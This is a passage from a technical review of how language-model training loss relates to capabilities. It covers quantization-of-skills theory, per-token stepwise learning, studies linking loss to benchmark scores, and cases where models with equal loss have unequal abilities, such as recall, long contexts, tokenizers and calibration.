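The guarantee also weakens as passages get longer. Excess loss adds up over tokens, so the same inequality bounds the total variation distance over *N* tokens by $\sqrt{Ne/2}$. With *e* = 0.01, this bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens and gives no information from there on, because total variation distance is always at most 1.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an example in which the passages really are that bad. They wrote about models of images, and credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre, but it carries over to text directly. Let *p* be a perfect model and *q* one that produces noise. Build a third model that, for each whole sequence, uses *p* with probability 1% and *q* with probability 99%. The probability it gives to a real sequence *x* satisfies

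$$\ln\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \ge \ln\left[0.01\,p(x)\right] = \ln p(x) - 4.61$$

Suppose a mixture uses a good language model for 1% of the sequences it writes from scratch and produces noise for the rest. Its loss is at most 4.61 nats (the natural logarithm of 100) per sequence higher than the good model's, which over 1,000 tokens is 0.0046 nats per token. Theis and colleagues note that the gaps between image models can run to thousands of nats even on tiny pictures, so nobody would notice a difference of 4.61. Conversely, a mixture that copies memorised training examples 99% of the time and uses a poor model otherwise gives convincing samples, and its loss is at most 4.61 nats higher than the poor model's.

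The paper also gives a good reply. People mostly use a model by giving it something real to work from, and real text quickly reveals which component is the better guide. The weight on the good component after it has read *x* is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,q(x)/p(x)}$$

Suppose the noise draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, for a loss of 10.8 nats per token, while the good model averages 2 nats. After one real token, the weight on the good model is about 98.5%, and after two it is above 99.999%. Nearly all of the 4.61 nats therefore falls at the start of the sequence. A chat assistant or programming tool always reads a request before it responds, so this defect would hardly matter there.

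The reply works because noise looks nothing like text. Suppose instead that the bad component matches the good one everywhere except on proof steps, where its loss is 2 nats higher per step. A prompt without any proof steps fits both components equally well, so the mixture keeps 99% of its weight on the bad one and will usually fail when asked for a proof. If one document in a thousand contains a proof, and documents are 1,000 tokens long, the mixture's average loss exceeds the good component's by at most 0.0000046 nats per token. A few correct proof steps in the prompt would mostly fix the failure, since after four the good component has about 97% of the weight.

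This construction is extreme, and there is no reason to think ordinary training produces anything so neat, but it shows that the loss alone can't rule out such a case. Whether rare skills lag like this depends on how training distributes its improvements.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an answer in which *f* is the central quantity. They conjecture that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. In this account, models learn quanta in order of how often they are useful, and larger models learn more of them.

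Suppose that the *k*-th quantum on the list is useful on a share $p_k$ of tokens, that these shares follow a power law, and that each token depends on one quantum. If a token has loss *a* when the model has the relevant quantum and *b* when it lacks it, a model with the first *n* quanta has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k, \qquad p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_n - a \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

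Each new quantum lowers the average loss by $(b-a)\,p_k$, which is again *g* times *f*. The steps are too small to see individually, but they add up to a smooth power law in *n*. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size, so the loss also follows a power law in model size.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 across six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, though a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend. With that exponent, their formula places the skill with *f* = 0.00001 at about number 4,000 on the list. When a model learns that skill, it still lacks quanta needed on nearly half of all tokens. With *g* = 2 everywhere, the excess loss would then be almost 1 nat, about 50,000 times the level at which the worst-case bound starts to offer a guarantee. Doubling the model's size would then add another 4,000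 quanta, which would each lower the loss by 0.00002 nats or less, and by about 0.05 nats together.

If this picture is roughly right, the scaling argument is much stronger than the bound suggests, because models learn rare skills long before the loss gets close to its floor. It would even be possible in principle to forecast when a model will learn a particular skill. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating this from how often the skill would help predict the training text.

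The amount of text also limits which rare skills a model learns. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples of a quantum to learn it, so a quantum half as common needs twice as much text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which applies their model to limited data, points out that repeated passes over a corpus create no new rare skills.

There is strong evidence for quanta in an artificial task but little in real language. Each input in the artificial task contained 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask had its own three bits, and the answer was whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. A small network's loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply, while its average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. The drops came roughly in order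 of frequency, starting with the most common subtasks.

Michaud and colleagues looked at how Pythia's loss on individual tokens of real text changed with model size. It dropped at one size on some tokens but improved at several sizes on most, which they explain by supposing that most tokens depend on many quanta. They concede that assuming gradual learning might be simpler, and call their assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest". They also had no repeat training runs, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

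They then tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that pulled its parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 the theory implies, but the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is a weak test. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the groups often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory treats skills as independent when many of them build on others.

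Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, take up the second objection. In their version, the time a model needs to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given what the model already knows, divided by the skill's frequency. For example, a network may learn to compute the eighth power of a number much more easily by first learning to square and then squaring three times than by learning the eighth power directly. A model could therefore learn a rare skill that combines familiar ones before a more common skill that doesn't.

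In one artificial task, 32 problems each combined a private component with one that they all shared. The loss on one problem dropped halfway when the network learned the private part, stayed there, and dropped again when it learned the shared part. In another task, changing only how often the simple and compound problems appeared determined whether the network learned the simple parts first or went straight to the compound answers. This complicates the scaling argument because the order of learning then depends on the data mixture as well as the loss. However, these are small networks on logic puzzles, and the one language task, writing numerals as English words, is narrow.

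### Do single tokens improve in steps?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the stepwise part of the claim in much larger experiments in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They ran more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They recorded the loss on each held-out token throughout training and fitted an S-shaped curve to it, which gave the loss before and after the drop and the drop's timing and sharpness.

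The drops in loss had much the same shape across tokens and differed mainly in timing. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced each token's curve with one average curve, shifted to that token's learning time. The result still closely matched the rate at which the average loss fell, and the same held when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model instead of training time. Many tokens' losses drop early and progressively fewer drop later, which gives the average loss curve its power-law shape.

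On average, tokens from books, papers and general web pages were learned first, then mathematics, and finally explicit reasoning and code. Rare tokens were learned later than common ones, as were tokens that need a long stretch of context to predict. Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to choose training documents for a small model, favouring those with many tokens whose loss was about to drop, and the validation loss fell 11% faster.

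This is good evidence that tokens improve at different times and that the smooth average conceals it, but weaker evidence that each token improves in a single step. An S-shaped curve has only one transition, so a token that improved in two or three stages would still get one fitted time, and a token that improved very gradually would get a wide curve. Reproducing the average doesn't show that the individual curves are right, since many kinds of curve can add up to the same total. The examples shown do look like real drops. As in the smaller models of Chang and colleagues, they came at similar times in separate runs, which partly answers the worry about noise.

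A skill can also appear to improve gradually even if the loss on every token drops suddenly. For example, the loss on two tokens that both need long division might drop at quite different times because one of them also needs a fact about currency.

### The claim of even improvement

nost argued nearly the opposite in 2021: that lower loss means a little more competence at everything, with hardly any sudden arrivals. The argument starts from the shape of the loss. Raising the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.02 saves 0.69 nats, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 saves only 0.02. An extra point of probability is therefore worth most where the model is worst. As a model grows, training should put the new capacity into its weakest areas first, so that even small models become passable at most things and larger ones go from seeming to understand 10% of the time to 11%, and so on.

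nost also drew on long experience of reading output from models of many sizes. Each increase in size was barely noticeable, and several together were obvious, but they could never point to one new thing that the larger model had learned.

The argument from the shape of the loss is right about the direction of the pressure, but it leaves out how often each skill is needed. Take a toy case in which a model has a fixed total of probability to share among its skills, and all skills are equally hard to improve. Let $f_k$ be the frequency of skill $k$ and $p_k$ the probability the model puts on the right token when that skill is needed. The average loss, $-\sum_k f_k \ln p_k$, is lowest when the return on further improvement, $f_k/p_k$, is the same for every skill, which makes $p_k$ proportional to $f_k$. A skill that is a hundred times rarer therefore ends up with a hundredth of the probability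 on the right token.

The argument also assumes that a model can improve at any skill in small steps. In the odd-or-even task above, a model that uses only two of the three relevant bits does no better than guessing, so its loss doesn't fall until it uses all three. Language skills probably range from this extreme to ones like style, where a model can always improve a little.

nost knew of one exception at the time of writing, arithmetic in GPT-3, and later added others from preliminary results of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Of four example tasks, two improved smoothly with size and two jumped at around 100 billion parameters. Some jumps of this kind come from the scoring. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that all-or-nothing marking can turn a steady rise in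 the probability of a correct answer into an apparent leap, and found mostly smooth curves when they used continuous measures. They allowed that some of the jumps might be real.

So the two accounts are closer than they sound. If most tokens depend on many quanta, as Michaud and colleagues suppose, improvement on any broad task will look gradual, much as nost described. Both accounts also make the worst case of the *e*/*f* bound unlikely in ordinary training, because under neither would a model perfect everything else while one moderately rare skill stays at zero. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* summarises a 2023 framework in which Arora and Goyal try to prove something similar, that a fall in loss implies improvement in individual skills and in combinations of them. Any such proof has to assume something about how a model's errors are spread over skills, because the bound alone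 allows all the errors to fall on one skill.

### Deriving the curve from the text itself

A smooth power law is consistent with the quantization model, but other mechanisms produce one too. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive one without any list of skills in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their theory uses two measurements of the text to describe how the loss falls with the number of training tokens, *P*, when model size and compute are not the constraint.

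The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, which they find to be roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. A sample of *P* tokens has random noise of about $P^{-1/2}$, so a model can only detect links that are stronger than that. Setting the two equal gives the longest distance over which the model can use earlier text, which grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. The second measurement is how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as the usable context gets longer, which goes as $n^{-\gamma}$. Combining them gives

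$$\text{excess loss} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent is 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.141. Ten times as much data should therefore cut the excess loss by about 35% on the stories and 28% on the articles. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models on both, and the losses fell at close to these rates over most of the range they tested. The quantization model's exponent, by contrast, comes from the scaling curve the model is meant to explain, or from the rough grouping of tokens.

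On this account, more data lowers the loss mainly because the model can make use of text further back. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found, that tokens which need long contexts improve late. It also means a smooth loss curve is not evidence for quanta in particular. But the theory doesn't predict when any given skill appears. It tracks the strongest statistical links between tokens at each distance, and a skill that matters on one token in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to those links. The tests also reach back only a few tens of tokens, enough for syntax and a few sentences of a story. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism governs models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

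## When lower loss goes with higher test scores

Lower average loss goes with higher scores on most of the skills that researchers test, though it guarantees little about rare skills. Researchers usually test with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Two studies from 2024 are the standard references for this pattern, and later work has shown more clearly where it holds.

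### Equal loss, equal scores

A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether two such models also have the same abilities. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the copies on 12 benchmarks, six in English and six in Chinese, covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, pronoun reference, exam questions and school mathematics problems.

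For each benchmark, the scores of all three model sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against training loss. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.95 or stronger. The relationship was much the same for another 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

Du and colleagues found no sign that, at the same pretraining loss, larger models are better at questions unlike their training text. Models with the same loss could have scored differently, because the loss is an average over every kind of document, while a benchmark score depends on the probabilities a model gives to particular answers to particular questions.

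Du and colleagues checked the result on two families that other groups had trained, Pythia and Meta's LLaMA. They took LLaMA's losses and its scores on six tasks from published charts, and most points for models of 7 to 65 billion parameters again fell on one curve. However, in the first tenth of its training, the largest model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing in the published charts caused this, but could not check. These results show that the pattern holds within each family, but not that the families share one curve, and Du and colleagues warn that losses measured on different training texts are not directly comparable.

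*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the result to models trained with a limited supply of new text, comparing several ways to get more training out of that text. Models of all sizes and training methods fell on one curve relating held-out bits per byte to benchmark results. On the harder benchmarks, the models scored barely above chance, so the paper uses the bits per byte of the correct answer there instead of accuracy.

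### Scores that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

On four of Du and colleagues' benchmarks, models of all three sizes scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. The 28 smaller models never did better than chance on any of them.

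All-or-nothing marking can make scores jump suddenly, so Du and colleagues also scored the two exam benchmarks with two measures that give partial credit. They used the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of one quarter scores 0.75. By both measures, models whose loss was above the threshold did no better than guessing.

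The threshold supports the scaling argument because lowering the loss brought new abilities, and they appeared at the same loss whatever the model's size. But it also weakens the argument, because someone who had only seen models with losses above 2.2 would have had no reason to expect those abilities or to predict when they would appear. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one tokenizer and one mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds are not guaranteed at larger scales.

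### Averages are easier to predict than single benchmarks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to forecast scores. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public text collections called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They measured each model's loss on held-out text from C4 and its average error rate over 46 benchmarks. They also took the average over the 17 benchmarks on which small models could clearly beat chance. The average error followed

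$$\text{Err}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

where *L* is the loss and the other letters are fitted constants. At a very high loss the last term vanishes and the error is ε, which should be close to the error rate from guessing. As the loss falls, the last term grows and the error drops. Because perplexity is $e^L$, this is a power law in perplexity.

Gadre and colleagues fitted the curve to six models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the error rates of models with 6.9 billion. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

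| Training text | HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | OpenBookQA (science questions) | MMLU | Average of 17 | Average of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 79.6% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | 25.7% | 8.4% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2.1% |
| RefinedWeb | 82.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% |

The forecasts of the averages were within 3%, but those for HellaSwag were badly wrong. The forecasts for MMLU were good, but predicting no progress would probably also have worked. Du and colleagues' models of this size were still at chance on MMLU after 500 billion tokens, and the models here had seen only 138 billion. The accuracy of the averages also depended on which models were in the fit, since leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the error on the 17-benchmark average for RedPajama from 0.05% to 10.6%.

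Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined Gadre and colleagues' results on each of the 46 benchmarks. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to fit.

This result contradicts Du and colleagues less directly than it may seem. Lourie and colleagues asked whether scores follow a simple curve that one could extrapolate. Scores on a benchmark with a threshold don't, even if models with equal loss always score alike on it. Some of the irregularity also comes from how the tests were set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved steadily in another group's, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other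 group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong options. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the closest wrong answer 5%, while a second gives them 20% and 25%. The second model's loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it picks the wrong answer.

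Small differences in loss are a poor guide to small differences in score. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), seven ways of altering the training text all beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%, but the model with the lowest loss ranked second in accuracy. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), small models' accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, while bits per byte on the same tasks followed smoother trends.

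### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

The best-known forecast of a model's final loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction came from fitting a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

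OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. This forecast needed larger trial models, with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

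The method works only if every trial model solves each problem at least occasionally, because it extrapolates the logarithm of the pass rate, and a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It can therefore forecast how much more reliable a model will become at something smaller models can sometimes do, but not the first success on a problem that all of them fail, which is the case that matters most for step four of the scaling argument. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task on which performance had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

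OpenAI predicted both the loss and the pass rate from compute. It did not use the predicted loss to work out the pass rate.

### The fixed training recipe

Most of these studies changed the scale of training and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) instead varied parts of the recipe separately, using more than 6,000 model checkpoints.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same |
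|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Model size, amount of text | Text mixture, tokenizer, architecture |
| Gadre and colleagues | Model size, amount of text, choice of three text collections | Tokenizer, architecture |
| OpenAI | Compute | Training method |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Text, tokenizer, architecture, size, training settings | The other main factors, in each comparison |

If models differ only in scale, a correlation between loss and ability is weak evidence that loss itself indicates ability, because more parameters and more text lower the loss and also improve most skills. Suppose a developer replaces some of the forum posts in the training text with mathematical proofs. The model's loss on ordinary web pages might rise slightly while its mathematics improves. An experiment that keeps the training mixture fixed can't detect this.

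Du and colleagues' result is stronger than a bare correlation because they varied both model size and the amount of training text. A small model trained on more text and a large model trained on less scored alike when they reached the same loss. Loss was therefore a better summary of a model's progress than its size or the amount of text alone. But both models trained on the same mixture of text, so they had the same things to learn in the same proportions.

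Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on benchmark answers depends heavily on the training text. They trained models of two designs on the same text: the transformer, which is the standard design for language models, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. The relation was nearly the same for both. The tokenizer also made little difference, and model size and training settings made almost none. But two models of the same design and size, one trained on C4 and the other on educational web pages, had the same average loss of 3.58 over five held-out collections, while their average losses on correct benchmark answers were 4.78 and 4.04, respectively.

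A 2026 review, *Small-Scale Experiments*, summarises such work by stating that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if the pretraining data is fixed. That is a stronger claim than Mayilvahanan and colleagues' measurements support. They recorded the loss on the correct answer, which can fall smoothly while a model still picks the wrong option. Their Mamba models never beat chance on one set of science questions, although the loss on the answers followed the curve.

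Two other results from 2026 suggest that average loss adds little information about particular abilities beyond what scale provides. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* compares three ways of predicting benchmark accuracy at the end of a training run from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million steps. Forecasts from loss missed by about 5.9 percentage points, forecasts from compute alone by 5.5, and forecasts from measures designed for each benchmark by 2.4. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, which is about choosing the mixture of training text, reports that predicting benchmark scores accurately required separate losses on more than 200 validation sets.

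How well loss predicts test scores can depend on the choice of held-out text, even within one development project. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, reports that ranking models by their loss on held-out training documents agreed with ranking them by benchmark scores only 42% of the time. With specially selected validation text, agreement rose to between 87% and 94%. Some of that gain results from how the text was selected, since one set was benchmark data and the developers had chosen another because it agreed with programming benchmarks.

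### Benchmarks that resemble the training text

Loss and test scores also correlate because the usual benchmarks are similar to ordinary web text. Researchers often test a base model on multiple-choice questions by computing its loss on each option after the question and counting the option with the lowest loss as its answer. The score therefore measures how well the model predicts a short piece of text.

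Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how close the two kinds of text are by comparing word frequencies. If *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of the benchmark and *P*(*w*) its share of the training text, their measure is

$$\text{UCE} = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

Kim and colleagues trained models of 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters on four text collections and tested them on ten benchmarks. Models scored higher on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training collection were closer to the benchmark's. The study measured closeness as the benchmark loss, in bits per word, of a very crude model based only on how common each word is in the training text. For the largest models, this measure correctly ranked three collections by score on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison.

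Kim and colleagues then deliberately made the training text more like the tests. From one collection, they kept the fifth of the documents whose words best matched seven chosen benchmarks, and trained models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters, the filtered text raised the average score on those benchmarks by about 4 percentage points. Scores on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend as the filter became stricter. Copied test questions explain little of the gain, which fell only from 4.1 to 3.4 points when the researchers removed documents that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) had reported that models do better on pronoun puzzles that resemble their training text, though it noted that those puzzles might simply be easier.

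So part of a benchmark score reflects vocabulary that the test shares with the training text, and a developer can raise that part without improving the model much at anything else. But shared vocabulary can't explain why larger models score higher, because word frequencies in a collection are the same whatever the size of the model trained on it. The improvement with scale that Du and colleagues measured must come from something more than matching those frequencies. Kim and colleagues' measure also failed to rank the collections correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

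## Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Du and colleagues compared models that differed only in scale and found that those with equal loss had equal scores. Other researchers have varied the network's design, the tokenizer or a single training setting, and found models with nearly the same loss but different abilities. Sometimes the model with the higher loss is more capable. Several mechanisms can cause this, and they affect the scaling argument in different ways.

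### Recall from earlier in the text

Most language models use attention, which computes, for each new token, how much weight to give every earlier one. The computation required grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have looked for more efficient designs. One family, gated convolutions, weights earlier tokens by their distance from the new one, using the same weights for every text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models of five designs on the Pile, a public text collection, to see what the more efficient designs lose.

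Arora and colleagues looked separately at tokens that a model can predict by recalling something from earlier in the same text. If a passage has already explained that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries", a model that can look back will predict "worries" the next time the phrase comes up. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text and had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data, so that the model was unlikely to have memorised the pair. These made up 6.4% of all tokens.

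| Model | Parameters (millions) | Loss, all tokens | Loss, recall tokens | Loss, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Attention | 360 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| Hyena (gated convolution) | 358 | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| RWKV (gated convolution) | 351 | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |

RWKV's average loss is only 0.03 nats higher than that of the attention model of the same size. On recall tokens the gap is 0.65 nats, which means the attention model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50% and RWKV about 26%. Recall tokens are only 6.4% of all tokens, so they add just 0.064 × 0.65 = 0.042 nats to the average gap. RWKV's very slightly lower loss on the other tokens reduces the gap by about 0.01.

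The small attention model's average loss is 0.12 nats worse than RWKV's, a large gap by the standards of scaling, yet its recall is far better. Among larger models, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a loss of 0.88 nats on recall tokens, compared with 1.23 nats for a Hyena model twenty times its size.

Arora and colleagues trace the difference to the fixed weights of convolutions. The fact a model needs may be ten tokens back in one text and nine in another, and a convolution has to cover each possible distance separately. They prove that gated convolutions need wider networks as texts get longer to recall several facts at once, whereas attention does not. They also tested the explanation by adding input-dependent operations to a convolutional model, only at positions where a pair of tokens repeats. With these operations in fewer than a tenth of its layers, the model reached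 a lower loss on the Pile than the attention model.

Their method for finding recall tokens catches only exact repeats, so it misses cases where a text refers back to something in different words. Recall is still a useful example because it is an ordinary skill, needed to follow instructions or examples in a prompt. Earlier work that Arora and colleagues cite links this kind of recall to how well models learn from examples in their context.

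### Text far back in a long document

Loss is an even weaker guide to ability when the useful text is thousands of tokens away. Developers used to judge whether a model could handle long documents by checking that its perplexity stayed low as the context grew. *Giraffe* (2023), a study of ways to extend the context, found that perplexity was less sensitive to a decline in this ability than tasks in which a model must find something in a long text, and that the two measures ranked the models differently. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* concluded that perplexity may only measure how well a model uses nearby text.

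Fang et al. (2025), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, proposed a repair called LongPPL. A reference model predicts every token in a set of long documents twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the most recent part. The method keeps a token only if the distant text makes a large difference and the token is then reasonably easy to predict. In the version that *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) sets out, which uses roughly the last 4,096 tokens as the short context, the conditions are

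$$\ell^{\text{short}}_i - \ell^{\text{long}}_i > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \ell^{\text{long}}_i < 2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the reference model's loss on token *i* in nats. The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to guess even with the whole document. LongPPL is then the perplexity of the model under test on the selected tokens alone:

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} \ell_i\right)$$

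with *K* the set of selected tokens and $\ell_i$ now the tested model's loss.

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied a selection of this kind to 10,000 stretches of government reports, almost all of them 32,768 tokens long, and kept only 1.42% of the tokens. If a model's loss is 2 nats higher on each kept token because it can't use distant text, its average loss rises by 0.0142 × 2 = 0.028 nats, and predicting ordinary prose slightly better would cancel that increase.

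Fang et al. found a correlation of −0.96 between models' LongPPL on government reports and their scores on LongBench, a set of tests on long texts. Ordinary perplexity on the same reports showed no correlation with those scores. They also fine-tuned models with extra weight on the tokens that depend on distant text, and scores on long-context benchmarks improved. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because it suggests that learning to predict these tokens contributes to long-context ability.

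A longer context may reduce loss on many tokens rather than just a few. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the context available to three models, starting from 2,000 tokens, and in almost all settings the loss fell on more than 40% of tokens and rose on a smaller share. Seeing more of a document gives a model more information about its subject and style, which may help a little on many tokens. Those gains can lower the average loss without showing that the model can find one particular figure 20,000 tokens back.

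LongPPL has its own weaknesses. The choice of tokens depends on the reference model, and *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excluded documents with fewer than ten selected tokens because their scores were sometimes extremely high. LongPPL also seems less suited to short chains of reasoning, for which *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, but 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

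### A tokenizer with longer tokens

Most tokenizers never join two words into one token. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction partway through building the vocabulary, so common phrases such as "by the way" became single tokens. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same vocabulary size and computing budget, one with an ordinary tokenizer and one with SuperBPE.

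The SuperBPE model had a slightly higher final loss than the baseline, 0.7482 bits per byte against 0.7465. Yet it averaged 43.8% on 30 benchmarks, against 39.8% for the baseline, and scored higher on 25 of them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it scored 44.7% against 36.5%.

Liu, Hayase and colleagues explain this by how the loss is spread across tokens. The SuperBPE model had fewer tokens with very low loss, because words like "the" and "of" mostly disappear into longer tokens, and fewer with very high loss. They argue that benchmarks tend to score the hard tokens, so a model that predicts those better can score higher on benchmarks even if its average loss is worse. When they left out just three tokens ("the", "of" and "to"), the SuperBPE model's loss was lower by 0.02 bits per byte. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the SuperBPE model still has to predict those words as parts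 of longer tokens, but it shows that leaving out a few tokens can reverse the ranking.

Nearly all of the gain came from the 12 multiple-choice tasks, which improved by almost 10 points, while the other 18 tasks improved by only about 0.3 points on average. School mathematics went from 6.4% to 6.7%, and one of the two programming tests got worse. On several of the multiple-choice tasks the ordinary model scored not far above guessing, so part of the SuperBPE model's gain may be skill at answering in that format. Bits per byte also depends somewhat on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo showed, and a gap of 0.0017 is too small to mean much. Two models with nearly the same loss therefore differed by several points on common benchmarks, but a large part of the difference may be specific to multiple-choice questions.

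### Accuracy and confidence

Loss and accuracy can also come apart on a single kind of question, because the loss depends on how sure the model is as well as on whether it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study a simplified case in which a model chooses between two answers and always has the same confidence in its choice. If it is right with frequency *a* and gives its chosen answer probability *c*, its average loss is

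$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Consider three such models, with invented figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Loss if confidence matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 90% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Well matched | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 88% | 99% | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The least accurate model has the lowest loss. The overconfident model incurs a loss of 4.6 nats on each mistake, so it would need an accuracy of 89.3% to match the loss of the model that is right 80% of the time. If its confidence were 99.9%, it would need 92.8%.

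This is less damaging for pretraining than it looks, as the last column shows. For a given accuracy, loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, and a developer can adjust a model's confidence with a single number without changing which answer it prefers. After that adjustment, the loss ranks the three models correctly. Pretraining also pushes confidence toward accuracy, since a model that is too sure or too unsure on ordinary text has a higher loss than it needs to.

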